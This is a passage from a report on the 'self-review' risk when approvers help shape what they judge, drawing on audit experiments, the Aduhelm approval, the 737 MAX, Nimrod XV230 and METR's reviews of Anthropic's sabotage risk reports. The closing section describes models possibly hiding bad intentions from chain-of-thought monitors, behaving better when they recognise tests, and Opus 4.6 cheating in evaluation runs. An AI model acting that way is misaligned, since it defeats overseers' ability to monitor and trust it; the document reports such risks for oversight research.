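The best evidence on payment is a randomised trial in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit. A private auditor visited each factory in the experiment three times a year, measured its pollution, recommended ways to control it and sent a report to the factory and the regulator.

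Factories normally choose and pay their own auditors. The average price of an audit was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the experiment, cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories. About half of them stayed in the normal system, and for the rest the researchers changed four things:

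- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

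Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories in the normal system. The first two rows of the table cover particles in smoke, and the last row covers all the pollutants. "Just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum.

| | Normal system | Changed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
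| Extra readings that auditors reported as within the limit, compared with the repeats | 29 points | 5 points |

In the normal system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, but repeat readings showed that 59% did. The changes reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once (15 in the second year), and the same firm reported more violations at the factories that couldn't choose their auditor, so the changes didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors.

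Factories under the changed system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The estimate falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped, so a few very dirty factories in the normal system account for much of the difference. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It rarely threatened to close a factory that was slightly over the limit, but usually threatened closure or cut off the electricity if pollution was more than ten times the limit.

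Because the researchers made the changes together, they can't tell how much each one contributed. Random assignment stopped factories from choosing a lenient auditor, but it must also have separated some auditors from clients they knew. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, though something else could have changed at the same time.

False reports fell by four fifths without a ban on giving advice. The auditors still had to recommend pollution controls.

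Most of what went wrong in Gujarat doesn't apply to a salaried regulator. A reactor company pays for ONR's time, but it can't hire a different nuclear regulator if ONR is too strict. The experiment is more relevant to private inspectors who compete for customers, as they did in English building control. The auditors in Gujarat must also have known that many of their readings were false. The prospect of a second check might not change the mind of an inspector who sincerely believes in her own suggestion.

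### Advising one side and then judging

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments that tested whether people can take one side and then judge impartially.

The first involved 139 professional auditors, who each read five accounting cases that the rules didn't clearly settle. Half were told that the company had hired them, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those told they were hired by the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. No real client was involved, and the auditors had good reason to be strict. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

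Some of the auditors had to work out their own figures before seeing the company's, but this made no significant difference. The comparison only weakly tests the DeepMind reviewers' advice to identify the routes to harm before reading the developer's version, since the auditors knew from the start whom they were working for.

The other two experiments are closer to joint shaping, because people gave advice before they judged. Each experiment had 112 participants in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller, each with their own adviser. Everyone read the same report about a company that was for sale. The buyer and the seller each estimated its value, and the advisers either endorsed their client's estimate or suggested changes.

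The advisers then gave the experimenters a private estimate, which they were asked to make as impartial as they could. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the value set by a panel of professors, which was $14 million. The averages still depended on whom they had advised:

| | Buyers' advisers | Sellers' advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |
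| Third experiment | $11.3 million | $16.5 million |

The advisers realised their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. In the second experiment, the buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by an average of $130,000, but the estimates were $4.2 million below the panel's figure. In the third, 57% of advisers bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the panel's, but only 25% were. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this kind of process "moral seduction", because professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. If they are right, asking an inspector whether she can still be objective is of little use, even if she answers honestly.

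How advisers were paid made surprisingly little difference to their private estimates. In the second experiment, some got a fixed fee, some got more if their client struck a better deal, and some could earn future business from the client. In the third, some advisers never met their clients, some sat next to them and some spent a few minutes getting to know them. Neither the type of payment nor how well advisers knew their clients had a significant effect.

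These results can't rule out effects of payment or familiarity, because each experiment had only 56 advisers, divided among six conditions. Advisers who never met their clients were less biased on average ($1.4 million in the client's favour, compared with $3.5 million for the others), though this could be due to chance. A few minutes of small talk is also very different from eight months of meetings about a safety case.

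Rewards for accuracy seem to have worked in Gujarat, but they didn't remove the bias here. The $3 reward may have been too small. Another reason may be that an auditor who has been making up readings knows how to become more accurate, while an adviser who sincerely believes that the company is worth $17 million doesn't. A safety case involves both kinds of judgement. An approver can check how long the red team took to get past the safeguards by running the test again. Judging whether the red team is a fair stand-in for real attackers is more like valuing a company, and there may be no panel of experts to settle the question.

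The advisers in the experiments had a client to serve, which weakens the comparison with regulators. An inspector who points out flaws in a safety case isn't supposed to be on the developer's side. The experiments are more relevant to officials who act as applicants' advisers, as in building control before the Grenfell fire.

The experiments also don't show whether the advisers became attached to their own advice. The advisers may have adopted their clients' point of view. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they may instead have wanted their private estimates to match what they had already said in public. The auditors in the first experiment favoured the company that had supposedly hired them even though they hadn't given any advice, so taking a side can be enough to cause some bias, but giving advice might add to it.

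### Rating agencies that sell other services

*Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) examines what happens when credit rating agencies also sell services, such as risk management advice, to the companies they rate. Since 2010, Indian agencies have had to disclose which companies buy these services and what share of each company's payments is for them.

Companies that bought other services from the credit rating agency that rated them had ratings about three notches higher, on a scale of roughly 20, than companies that didn't. But strong companies were also much more likely to buy these services. Almost a third of the ratings in the top category went to companies that bought them, compared with less than 1% of the ratings below investment grade. Baghai and Becker therefore compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same company in the same year.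 Agencies that sold the company other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that didn't.

Companies that bought advisory services from the agency rating them defaulted more often than others with the same rating. The more they paid, the higher their ratings and the higher their default rates for a given rating. If the agency had rated them higher only because it knew them better, they should have defaulted about as often as the others. The extra defaults are therefore good evidence that the ratings were too generous, though they don't prove that the payments were the reason. A company might prefer to buy services from an agency that already rates it generously.

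Most of these analysts probably weren't judging their own advice. The agencies sold other services through separate subsidiaries, with internal barriers that were supposed to keep commercial interests away from the analysts. If the payments influenced the ratings, they did so despite these barriers.

One service that agencies sell comes much closer to self-review. An agency will tell a company what its rating would be after, say, a merger it's considering. According to Baghai and Becker, the same analysts give these opinions and produce the ratings. In 2001, the chief executive of the agency Fitch said that if you guarantee a company a top rating, "it becomes more difficult to change your mind afterwards". Fitch began selling such assessments the following year.

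An approver's advance promise about evidence could create the same difficulty. The Indian disclosures don't separate rating assessments from other services, so they can't show whether giving an advance opinion makes an agency more lenient later.

Other studies of payment don't all agree. Baghai and Becker cite one by Butler and Cornaggia, which found no relationship between what American companies paid rating agencies and the ratings their bonds received. But the sample was small, so an effect of 0.3 notches would be easy to miss. The payments and the market were also different.

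Accounting firms that sell consulting to the companies they audit have a similar conflict of interest, which is why the Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts the practice. The effects of this conflict are harder to measure because a company usually has only one auditor at a time, so researchers can't compare two auditors' opinions of the same accounts. They have to compare different companies instead, and a company that buys a lot of consulting may be reorganising in a way that makes its accounts unusual anyway.

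The answer may also depend on what researchers count as a bad audit. An auditor who lets a client exaggerate its profits a little might still warn investors if the client was about to go bankrupt, because not warning them could lead to a lawsuit. So a study of profit figures could correctly find leniency even if a study of bankruptcy warnings correctly found none.

### Returning to the same factory

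Western brands often send auditors to check working conditions in their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations if they had been to the factory before, or if the supplier rather than the brand paid for the audit. Less experienced and less highly trained teams also reported fewer violations. General experience therefore seems to help auditors find problems, but experience of a particular factory may make them less likely to do so.

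However, the factory may have fixed what the auditor found the first time. We therefore can't tell from the number of violations alone whether the auditor has become complacent or the earlier audit led the factory to improve.

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) avoided this problem by looking at product recalls from medical device factories, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects. The study examined 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher.

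An inspector's findings predicted future recalls well on her first visit to a factory but much less well on later visits, Ball says in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). The risk of a recall also rose when the same inspector returned, whatever she reported. If factories had mostly been fixing the problems she found, the risk should have fallen.

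Citeline's *BFFs With FDA*, a trade press article, puts the increase at 57% after an inspector's third visit. That figure is based on relatively few inspections. The appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality* lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, which leaves 285 third or later visits, about 6% of the total.

The factories may have changed too. In Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study*, Siemsen suggests that a factory can relax its standards once it is familiar with an inspector. If factory staff have learned what she usually checks, she could miss more problems without becoming more lenient.

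The researchers estimate that rotating inspectors would prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%. They projected this from past inspections, so a trial might show a smaller benefit. The FDA may have been more likely to send an inspector back to a factory that she knew had problems, and such a factory would probably have had more recalls whoever inspected it. A recall also depends on someone noticing the defect.

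Of these studies, this one is the most relevant to a salaried regulator, because FDA inspectors work for the government and the factories don't pay them a fee. In Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017), Shah says that the FDA spent a decade building more collaborative relationships with manufacturers, and that the study shows a clear risk in doing so. But the study measured repeat visits, and an inspector can visit a factory repeatedly without having a collaborative relationship with its manager.

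### Judging one's own suggestions

None of these studies isolates the effect of a reviewer's own contribution to the work under review. The laboratory advisers judged a company after advising on its price, but they had also taken a client's side. A returning FDA inspector may be checking repairs prompted by her earlier findings, but she also knows the managers. In Gujarat, auditors made recommendations in both systems, so the experiment can't show whether making them affected the auditors' judgment.

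Duflo and colleagues mention a study by Griffin and Tang that comes a little closer. It compared two teams at the same rating agency, one that rated complex debt securities and one that monitored those ratings internally. The monitoring team was more accurate, and where the two disagreed, the difference predicted later downgrades. This could be because people find it hard to see the faults in their own ratings. But the rating team was also more concerned with winning business, which would explain the result just as well.

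An experiment could separate these causes, but it would need at least three groups. If it compared only reviewers who advised on drafts with reviewers who saw just the finished safety cases, and the advisers missed more flaws, the reason could be the weeks they had spent with the developer rather than the suggestions they had made.

A third group of reviewers would solve this problem. They would read the same drafts, attend the same meetings and write suggestions of their own, but the developer would adopt someone else's suggestions. Everyone would get the same fixed fee, and every finished case would contain the same faulty safeguard. If the reviewers who had suggested the safeguard missed the fault more often than the third group, that would be evidence of a self-review threat. If both groups missed it equally often, and more often than the reviewers who saw only the finished case, the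 more likely cause would be their time with the developer.

The researchers would have to choose at random whose suggestions the developer adopted. Otherwise, the developer might pick the best ones, and the reviewers who made them might already be better at spotting faults. The researchers would also need several reviewers to suggest the same safeguard independently, so that some would see their own idea adopted and others would see someone else get the credit. That would be difficult to arrange with real regulators, but fairly easy with invented safety cases and retired inspectors.

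## What did inquiries find where approvers had worked closely with applicants?

In 2021, the FDA approved an Alzheimer's drug after its staff had spent a year analysing the trial data with the manufacturer. Congressional investigators later obtained minutes and emails from that year, so outsiders can see in unusual detail how the agency helped the manufacturer. Inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, describe two other ways that producing a safety argument can get mixed up with judging it.

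### A joint working group

The drug, aducanumab (sold as Aduhelm), removes clumps of a protein called amyloid from the brain. Its manufacturer, Biogen, began two large trials in 2015 to test whether it slowed patients' decline. In March 2019, an independent committee concluded from the interim results that the trials were unlikely to succeed, so Biogen stopped them. When the rest of the data came in, one trial was positive but the other, which had the same design, was not.

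At a conference that May, Biogen's head of research told Billy Dunn about these findings. Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, suggested a formal meeting. The two sides met on 14 June and agreed that they should analyse the data together in a working group.

*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022) reports on an 18-month investigation by the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees. The investigation found that the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020, when Biogen completed its application. More than 40 of these were meetings of their joint working group.

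FDA staff went further than commenting on a draft. They did part of the applicant's analysis, after both sides had seen the results. The group wanted to know why two identical trials had disagreed, and any explanation that discounted the negative trial would help the drug. There may have been a good explanation, such as patients in one trial receiving more of the drug. But the group was free to pick a favourable analysis, and Registered Reports take away that freedom.

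The FDA's statisticians took part in the working group at first. In September 2019, their reviewer told colleagues that the data did not amount to substantial evidence that the drug worked. Dunn, by contrast, thought the positive trial might be "a home run". From about October, after the statisticians raised concerns about the analyses, the FDA stopped inviting them to the group and did not consult them on the final details of the statistical models.

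The neuroscience staff and the statisticians had both worked with Biogen, but the statisticians still objected. The group came to agree partly because its critics were no longer in it. The later split between the two offices therefore doesn't show whether the collaboration made the neuroscience staff lenient, or how far it changed anyone's mind.

### The shared briefing document

The FDA often consults a committee of outside experts before it decides on a drug. The company and the FDA normally write separate briefing documents for the committee, but for aducanumab they wrote one together. The FDA had done this only nine times before, always for cancer drugs. In those cases, the cancer office had first made sure that the FDA's reviewers agreed with one another, but the neuroscience office did not do this for aducanumab.

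The document had separate sections for Biogen's arguments and the FDA's responses. The FDA showed Biogen drafts of its responses, so the company could adjust its arguments to them. In October 2020, the FDA also asked Biogen to move a paragraph from the FDA's response into Biogen's section, and the paragraph appeared there in the final version. A committee member might have thought the sections gave two separate opinions, although the FDA had written part of both.

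The statisticians learned of the joint document only when they received a draft, two or three days before their comments were due, although others had been working on it for at least a month. The FDA made some changes in response, but its internal review later found that the document leaned towards approval and did not give the two offices' views equal weight. According to MedCity News' *FDA panel rejects studies on Biogen drug for Alzheimer's* (2020), the FDA described the positive trial in its material as "highly persuasive".

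The committee was not persuaded. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025), a report by the US health department's inspector general, gives the votes from its meeting on 6 November 2020:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the positive trial, on its own, strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does an earlier, smaller trial support this? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
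| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects amyloid? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering all the data, can the positive trial be the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

RAPS's *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* reports that several advisory committee members thought both the FDA and Biogen were promoting the positive trial. According to BioCentury's *Aducanumab panel criticizes FDA as it rebukes Alzheimer's candidate* (2020), they accused the FDA of bias in how it presented the analyses.

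The outsiders on the committee therefore resisted a document that the FDA and the applicant had written together. It helped that they knew about the criticisms from the FDA's statistical reviewer and saw that nobody had answered them. If the FDA had settled its internal disagreement privately before the meeting, the committee might have had fewer grounds for objecting.

### A different route to approval

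The FDA doesn't have to follow its advisers. It kept considering the drug for ordinary approval, which requires evidence that patients benefit, until an internal council of experts also gave unfavourable feedback on 7 April 2021. Within three weeks, it had switched to accelerated approval, which lets it rely on a surrogate (a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit) while the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit.

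The surrogate was the removal of amyloid. In November, Dunn had told the advisory committee that the FDA was not using amyloid in this way. The FDA had also said in its 2018 guidance, which was still in force, that there was no sufficiently reliable evidence that an effect on amyloid would predict a benefit. The FDA did not put the new question to the committee or the internal council. It approved the drug on 7 June, and three committee members resigned in protest.

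The FDA had reasons for changing course. It told the congressional investigators that trials of two similar drugs had linked removing amyloid to a benefit for patients, and that some of this evidence was not available in November. Patients also had few alternatives. When senior officials discussed the decision on 26 April, the heads of the FDA's biologics and cancer centres agreed with the office that had worked with Biogen and supported accelerated approval, while the head of the biostatistics office opposed it. Either the evidence was better than the critics thought, or the officials who supported approval relied on that office's account of it.

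The FDA also influenced the drug's label. The trials had included only patients with early-stage Alzheimer's, and Biogen asked which patients the label should cover. The FDA suggested a draft that covered everyone with the disease. It later argued that there was no reason to think the drug would bind to amyloid only in the early stages, and that a narrower label would exclude patients once their disease progressed.

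Some of Biogen's staff worried that the company would lose credibility by supporting such a broad label. But an internal document recorded that Biogen had "NO plan to push back". A month after approval, following criticism from doctors, the FDA narrowed the label at Biogen's request.

An applicant may be a poor check on the approver's ideas. If an inspector suggests a classifier that the developer's engineers doubt will work, the developer may build it anyway without objecting, because the inspector decides whether to approve the case. She might take the developer's silence as agreement.

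### Two verdicts on the collaboration

Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained about the collaboration in December 2020, and the FDA's Office of Medical Policy completed an internal review on 30 May 2021, eight days before the approval. The review found no evidence that the contacts before Biogen applied were inappropriate, given how badly patients needed a treatment. But it found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects", that the FDA had tackled its internal dispute too late, and that the FDA should not have used a joint briefing document while its own reviewers disagreed.

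The head of the Office of Medical Policy had supported accelerated approval at the April briefing, so the office's staff were reviewing the history of a decision their own director had endorsed. This makes the criticisms more credible than the reassurance.

The House committees were harsher. They called the collaboration on the briefing document inappropriate, and pointed out that the FDA had agreed to the working group before anyone had done the analyses that might have justified optimism. They also criticised the record-keeping. According to one FDA reviewer, Biogen kept the records of the working group's meetings and emailed them to the FDA. At least 66 other calls and email exchanges had no official record. The committees recommended that the FDA document every substantive contact and set rules for joint briefing documents, but did not recommend that it stop working with companies before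 they apply.

The FDA replied that frequent contact with companies is part of its job, according to Axios' *Congressional probe faults FDA on Biogen Alzheimer's drug approval* (2022). Fortune's *Alzheimer's drug approval by FDA 'rife with irregularities,' Congress finds* (2022) quotes the agency as saying the decision "was based on our scientific evaluation of the data". The FDA had already begun some of the changes the committees wanted.

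Nobody knows whether this was a false approval. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, restricted coverage of the drug in 2022, and Biogen stopped selling it and ended the confirmatory trial in 2024. Biogen gave financial reasons, according to an update to *Aducanumab Setback* (Gutis, 2020). Two similar drugs have since received ordinary approval, though another, from Roche, failed in two trials. Amyloid may have been a better surrogate than the critics believed, but that doesn't show aducanumab itself helps patients.

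### When the applicant does the approver's work

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that the size and position of the engines had changed how the aircraft handled. Boeing added software called MCAS to make it handle like earlier 737s. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that MCAS had pushed the aircraft's noses down because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that they were about to stall.

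The FAA had approved the design in 2017, but it had delegated some of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid them. Such delegation is almost the reverse of joint shaping, in which the approver does part of the applicant's work.

After the second crash, the FAA set up an international panel of regulators, which also included people from the FAA itself and from NASA. The panel delivered Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that October. Its main findings about the approval were:

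- The FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design, and they did not know enough about MCAS, as Insurance Journal (2019) reports.
- Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the system, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019).
- The FAA's limited knowledge and involvement meant that it could not properly assess the certification work Boeing proposed, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019).
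- Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA had faced "undue pressures".

Closer contact between the FAA and Boeing might have helped. An FAA engineer who understood MCAS while Boeing was still designing it could have asked what would happen if the sensor failed, much as HSE asked whether one fault could disable both of the EPR's computer platforms. The FDA's neuroscience staff, by contrast, knew aducanumab's data extremely well, and the question was whether they could still judge it fairly.

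PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) reports the panel's finding that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system. More meetings would not have been enough, because an inspector without that expertise could spend months with the designers and simply adopt their view of it. If Boeing withheld information, as the panel also found, the FAA also needed a way to discover what it hadn't been told.

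Helping a developer shape its safety case and delegating approval work to its staff also create different risks. An inspector who suggested a safeguard may fail to notice its faults, and a second opinion could help. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA might notice a fault but fear the consequences of reporting it to colleagues who want the aircraft finished on time. That employee needs protection from Boeing, or the FAA could take the work back.

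The FAA responded by appointing an independent board of experts to evaluate the redesigned software. In a preliminary summary of its own review, it listed the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as safety issues, and discussed the international panel's report. In 2020, a House committee published an investigation and Congress passed a law to reform aircraft certification.

### A safety case that missed the danger

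On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had met a hot surface or another heat source in a part of the aircraft that the crew could not reach and that had no fire protection, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

The RAF's Nimrod aircraft already had a safety case when Nimrod XV230 was lost. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230* reproduces the official inquiry's summary of how it was written. BAE Systems, a defence company, wrote the first two phases between 2001 and 2005. A Ministry of Defence project team wrote the third, with QinetiQ, another company, as independent adviser. The ministry had therefore helped write a safety case for which it was also the customer and approver.

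Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, reported in October 2009 that the safety case had been the best opportunity to find serious design flaws that had lain dormant for years. He called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers, as quoted in Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. He found that it left hazards open and that people signed it off without reading it properly. He criticised all three organisations and ten individuals by name.

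The organisations also had a warning while they were still working on the safety case. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod, and the inquiry said this should have been a "wake up call". Such an incident undermines any claim to have identified and controlled the fire hazards, so the argument should have been re-examined.

Having written part of the safety case may have made the ministry less critical of it, but carelessness alone could have produced the same result, since a team that had written none of it could also have signed it without reading it. The self-review threat concerns how people judge work they examine, and much of the problem here was that the ministry hardly examined the safety case.

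QinetiQ's failure is more troubling for anyone who hopes that a separate reviewer will solve the problem. In the invented example of 1,000 safety cases, the second reviewer helped only because he caught most of the unsound cases that reached him. A reviewer who signs without reading catches none, and may even make the first reviewer less careful, because the first reviewer believes someone else is checking. The contractors who reviewed the EPR for HSE were useful because they worked through the designers' responses.

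BAE said that nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident, and QinetiQ promised to learn from the report, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That December, Haddon-Cave's *Nimrod Review* (2009) said the ministry had accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations. The ministry agreed to create an independent authority for military airworthiness and to change its approach to safety cases. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, the inquiry had criticised a culture of "paper safety" and wanted shorter cases that are easier to understand. Busy reviewers would have less excuse for not reading a shorter case.

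### How often close contact does harm

Inquiries usually start with a failure, so they can show how close contact goes wrong but not how often. Suppose a regulator worked closely with the developers of 80 out of 100 approved products, and 5% of products fail with or without close contact. Four of the five failures would then involve close contact, even though it had no effect on the failure rate. The Grenfell inquiry has the same limitation. No comparable inquiry examined the EPR's control systems, where the regulator's objections led to what looks like a real improvement.

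The inspector general's report on accelerated approvals comes closer to measuring how often such problems occur, because it also covered drugs that nobody had complained about. Investigators examined 24 approvals and found problems with aducanumab and similar ones with two other drugs, eteplirsen (for a fatal muscle disease) and a drug meant to prevent premature births. All three were among ten approvals chosen because people the investigators interviewed had concerns about them. The other 14 were chosen at random from the remaining 268 approvals, and the investigators found no such problems with them.

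That is reassuring, but 14 is a small number. If one in ten of the remaining approvals had similar problems, the chance that a random sample of 14 would contain none of them is:

0.9¹⁴ = 23%.

If one in five did, the chance would be about 4%, so the true figure is probably below one in five, but one in ten is quite possible.

The report's appendix also lists more meetings with the company for the three drugs, an average of about 12 per drug, compared with fewer than four for the other 21. It lists only eight for aducanumab, far fewer than the congressional investigators found. Contact may have led to worse decisions, or difficult applications may need more meetings. One cancer drug had 15 meetings and raised no concerns. The sample contains only approved drugs, so it can't show how often the FDA worked closely with a company and then turned its drug down.

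Eteplirsen's history resembles aducanumab's. The company wanted approval based on improvements in patients' mobility, but the FDA decided that this wasn't feasible and that the company could focus on a muscle protein instead. FDA staff helped reanalyse the data. The review team still thought the effect on the protein was too small, but the director of the FDA's drug centre approved the drug. A senior colleague formally disputed the decision, complaining among other things that the director had played an unusually large part in the early review and had made clear an intention to approve the drug whatever the team concluded. The FDA's commissioner upheld the approval and found the director's involvement appropriate.

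Between 2019 and 2021, the FDA cited eteplirsen when it approved three more drugs for the same disease based on their similar effects on the same protein. One reviewer saw no clear evidence that the effect was likely to predict a benefit, but felt bound by the earlier approvals. A questionable approval can therefore lower the standard for later applicants, including those that received little help.

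The HHS inspector general recommended that an FDA council of senior officials from different centres advise on an application in certain circumstances, such as when FDA reviewers disagree. The FDA refused, partly because it thought this would waste resources. It also wanted to keep some senior officials uninvolved so that they could decide any later appeal over a drug's withdrawal. The law requires someone who took no part in proposing the withdrawal to decide the appeal, and the FDA argued that officials who had advised on the drug might not qualify. The inspector general closed this recommendation in May 2026 without the FDA having adopted it, and closed another, on documenting meetings with companies, as implemented.

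## How do outside evaluators shape AI developers' safety cases?

An AI developer that wants an outside opinion on its safety case usually has to arrange one itself. It invites an evaluator, decides which documents and people the evaluator has access to, and receives comments on a draft. The developer alone then decides whether to release the model, though the evaluator may be able to criticise the case in public, depending on the contract.

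The developer therefore approves its own system, and the evaluator never has to defend a licence it granted. But the evaluator does publish an opinion under its own name. If the developer has rewritten the case to answer the evaluator's comments, that opinion is partly about the evaluator's own work. METR, the non-profit that reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, has published enough about these exchanges for outsiders to follow some of them.

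### Anthropic's first sabotage report

In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two models it had already released. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of its successors. The report concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. It described the exercise as practice for obligations that Anthropic might later have under its own safety policy.

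METR officially began reviewing Anthropic's sabotage risk report on 20 August, when it received a draft. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a few of its staff had already commented informally on earlier drafts. METR saw the full text, including passages Anthropic planned to withhold from the public, along with a draft review by another Anthropic team and sample data from tests of the model's behaviour. It could also question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming had almost none of this access.

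METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assumptions that its assessment would depend on. One concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions. But if training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, it may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

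This is about as useful as comments on a draft can be. METR asked a question, without suggesting a remedy, and the answer weakened Anthropic's argument. Someone who had only the draft would have had little reason to doubt the original claim.

METR was less able to check other answers. It wanted to look for discrepancies by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's responses, but had managed only one interview by the time it published. It also couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of growth in its models' effective computing power. With checks this limited, a developer that tried to mislead METR might well have succeeded.

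An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three and nine, some of them new. METR still thought that:

- the model could have learned to hide bad intentions without ever putting them into words;
- it might recognise tests and behave better in them;
- Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

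METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was low.

Anthropic was revising a document about models that people were already using, so the drop from 23 issues to 12 doesn't mean that Claude became safer. METR's advice could still affect later models. For instance, METR had suggested that Anthropic avoid unnecessary training pressure on a model's reasoning, and found it promising that Anthropic proposed steps toward this.

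### One review before revision and one after

In 2026, METR began publishing separate reviews of the original and revised versions of a report. On 11 February, Anthropic gave METR a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR sent back a draft review on 25 February, Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March, and METR wrote a second review. METR (2026) recommends that readers refer to the first review, which covers the original report.

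The same people wrote both reviews, so the self-review threat still applies to the second, but readers can compare the two to see what METR's comments changed. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists nine issues that METR dropped after the revision, two of them significant. One was that Anthropic expected dangerous goals to come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, although other kinds of training might produce them too. The other was that Anthropic should specify more precisely, ideally in a testable form, which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

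Some of the exchange between Anthropic and METR stayed private. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and it told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. It also said that people had done a basic check of those tasks, and described the results of further scans. METR then downgraded a significant issue to a minor one. Readers learn that the explanation satisfied METR, but they can't examine the evidence.

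Private information could also make METR more doubtful. Anthropic had tested whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the published results suggested. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to think that other experiments in the report contained mistakes nobody had caught.

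METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It had two main objections to Anthropic's argument. The first was that Anthropic's tests for hidden goals would reveal little if the model could tell they were artificial. Opus 4.6 had also cheated in 19 runs while METR was measuring its abilities, compared with five for its predecessor, though METR had not checked the two models in quite the same way. The cheating made METR suspect that Anthropic's tests had missed other problems. The second was that Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of the model's abilities came from a survey of 16 employees.

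### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic relied on the same survey in its broader Risk Report of February 2026, where it argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The 16 respondents judged whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could. Five had originally answered that this was likely or already possible, but according to Anthropic they had misread the question or became more pessimistic when it followed up.

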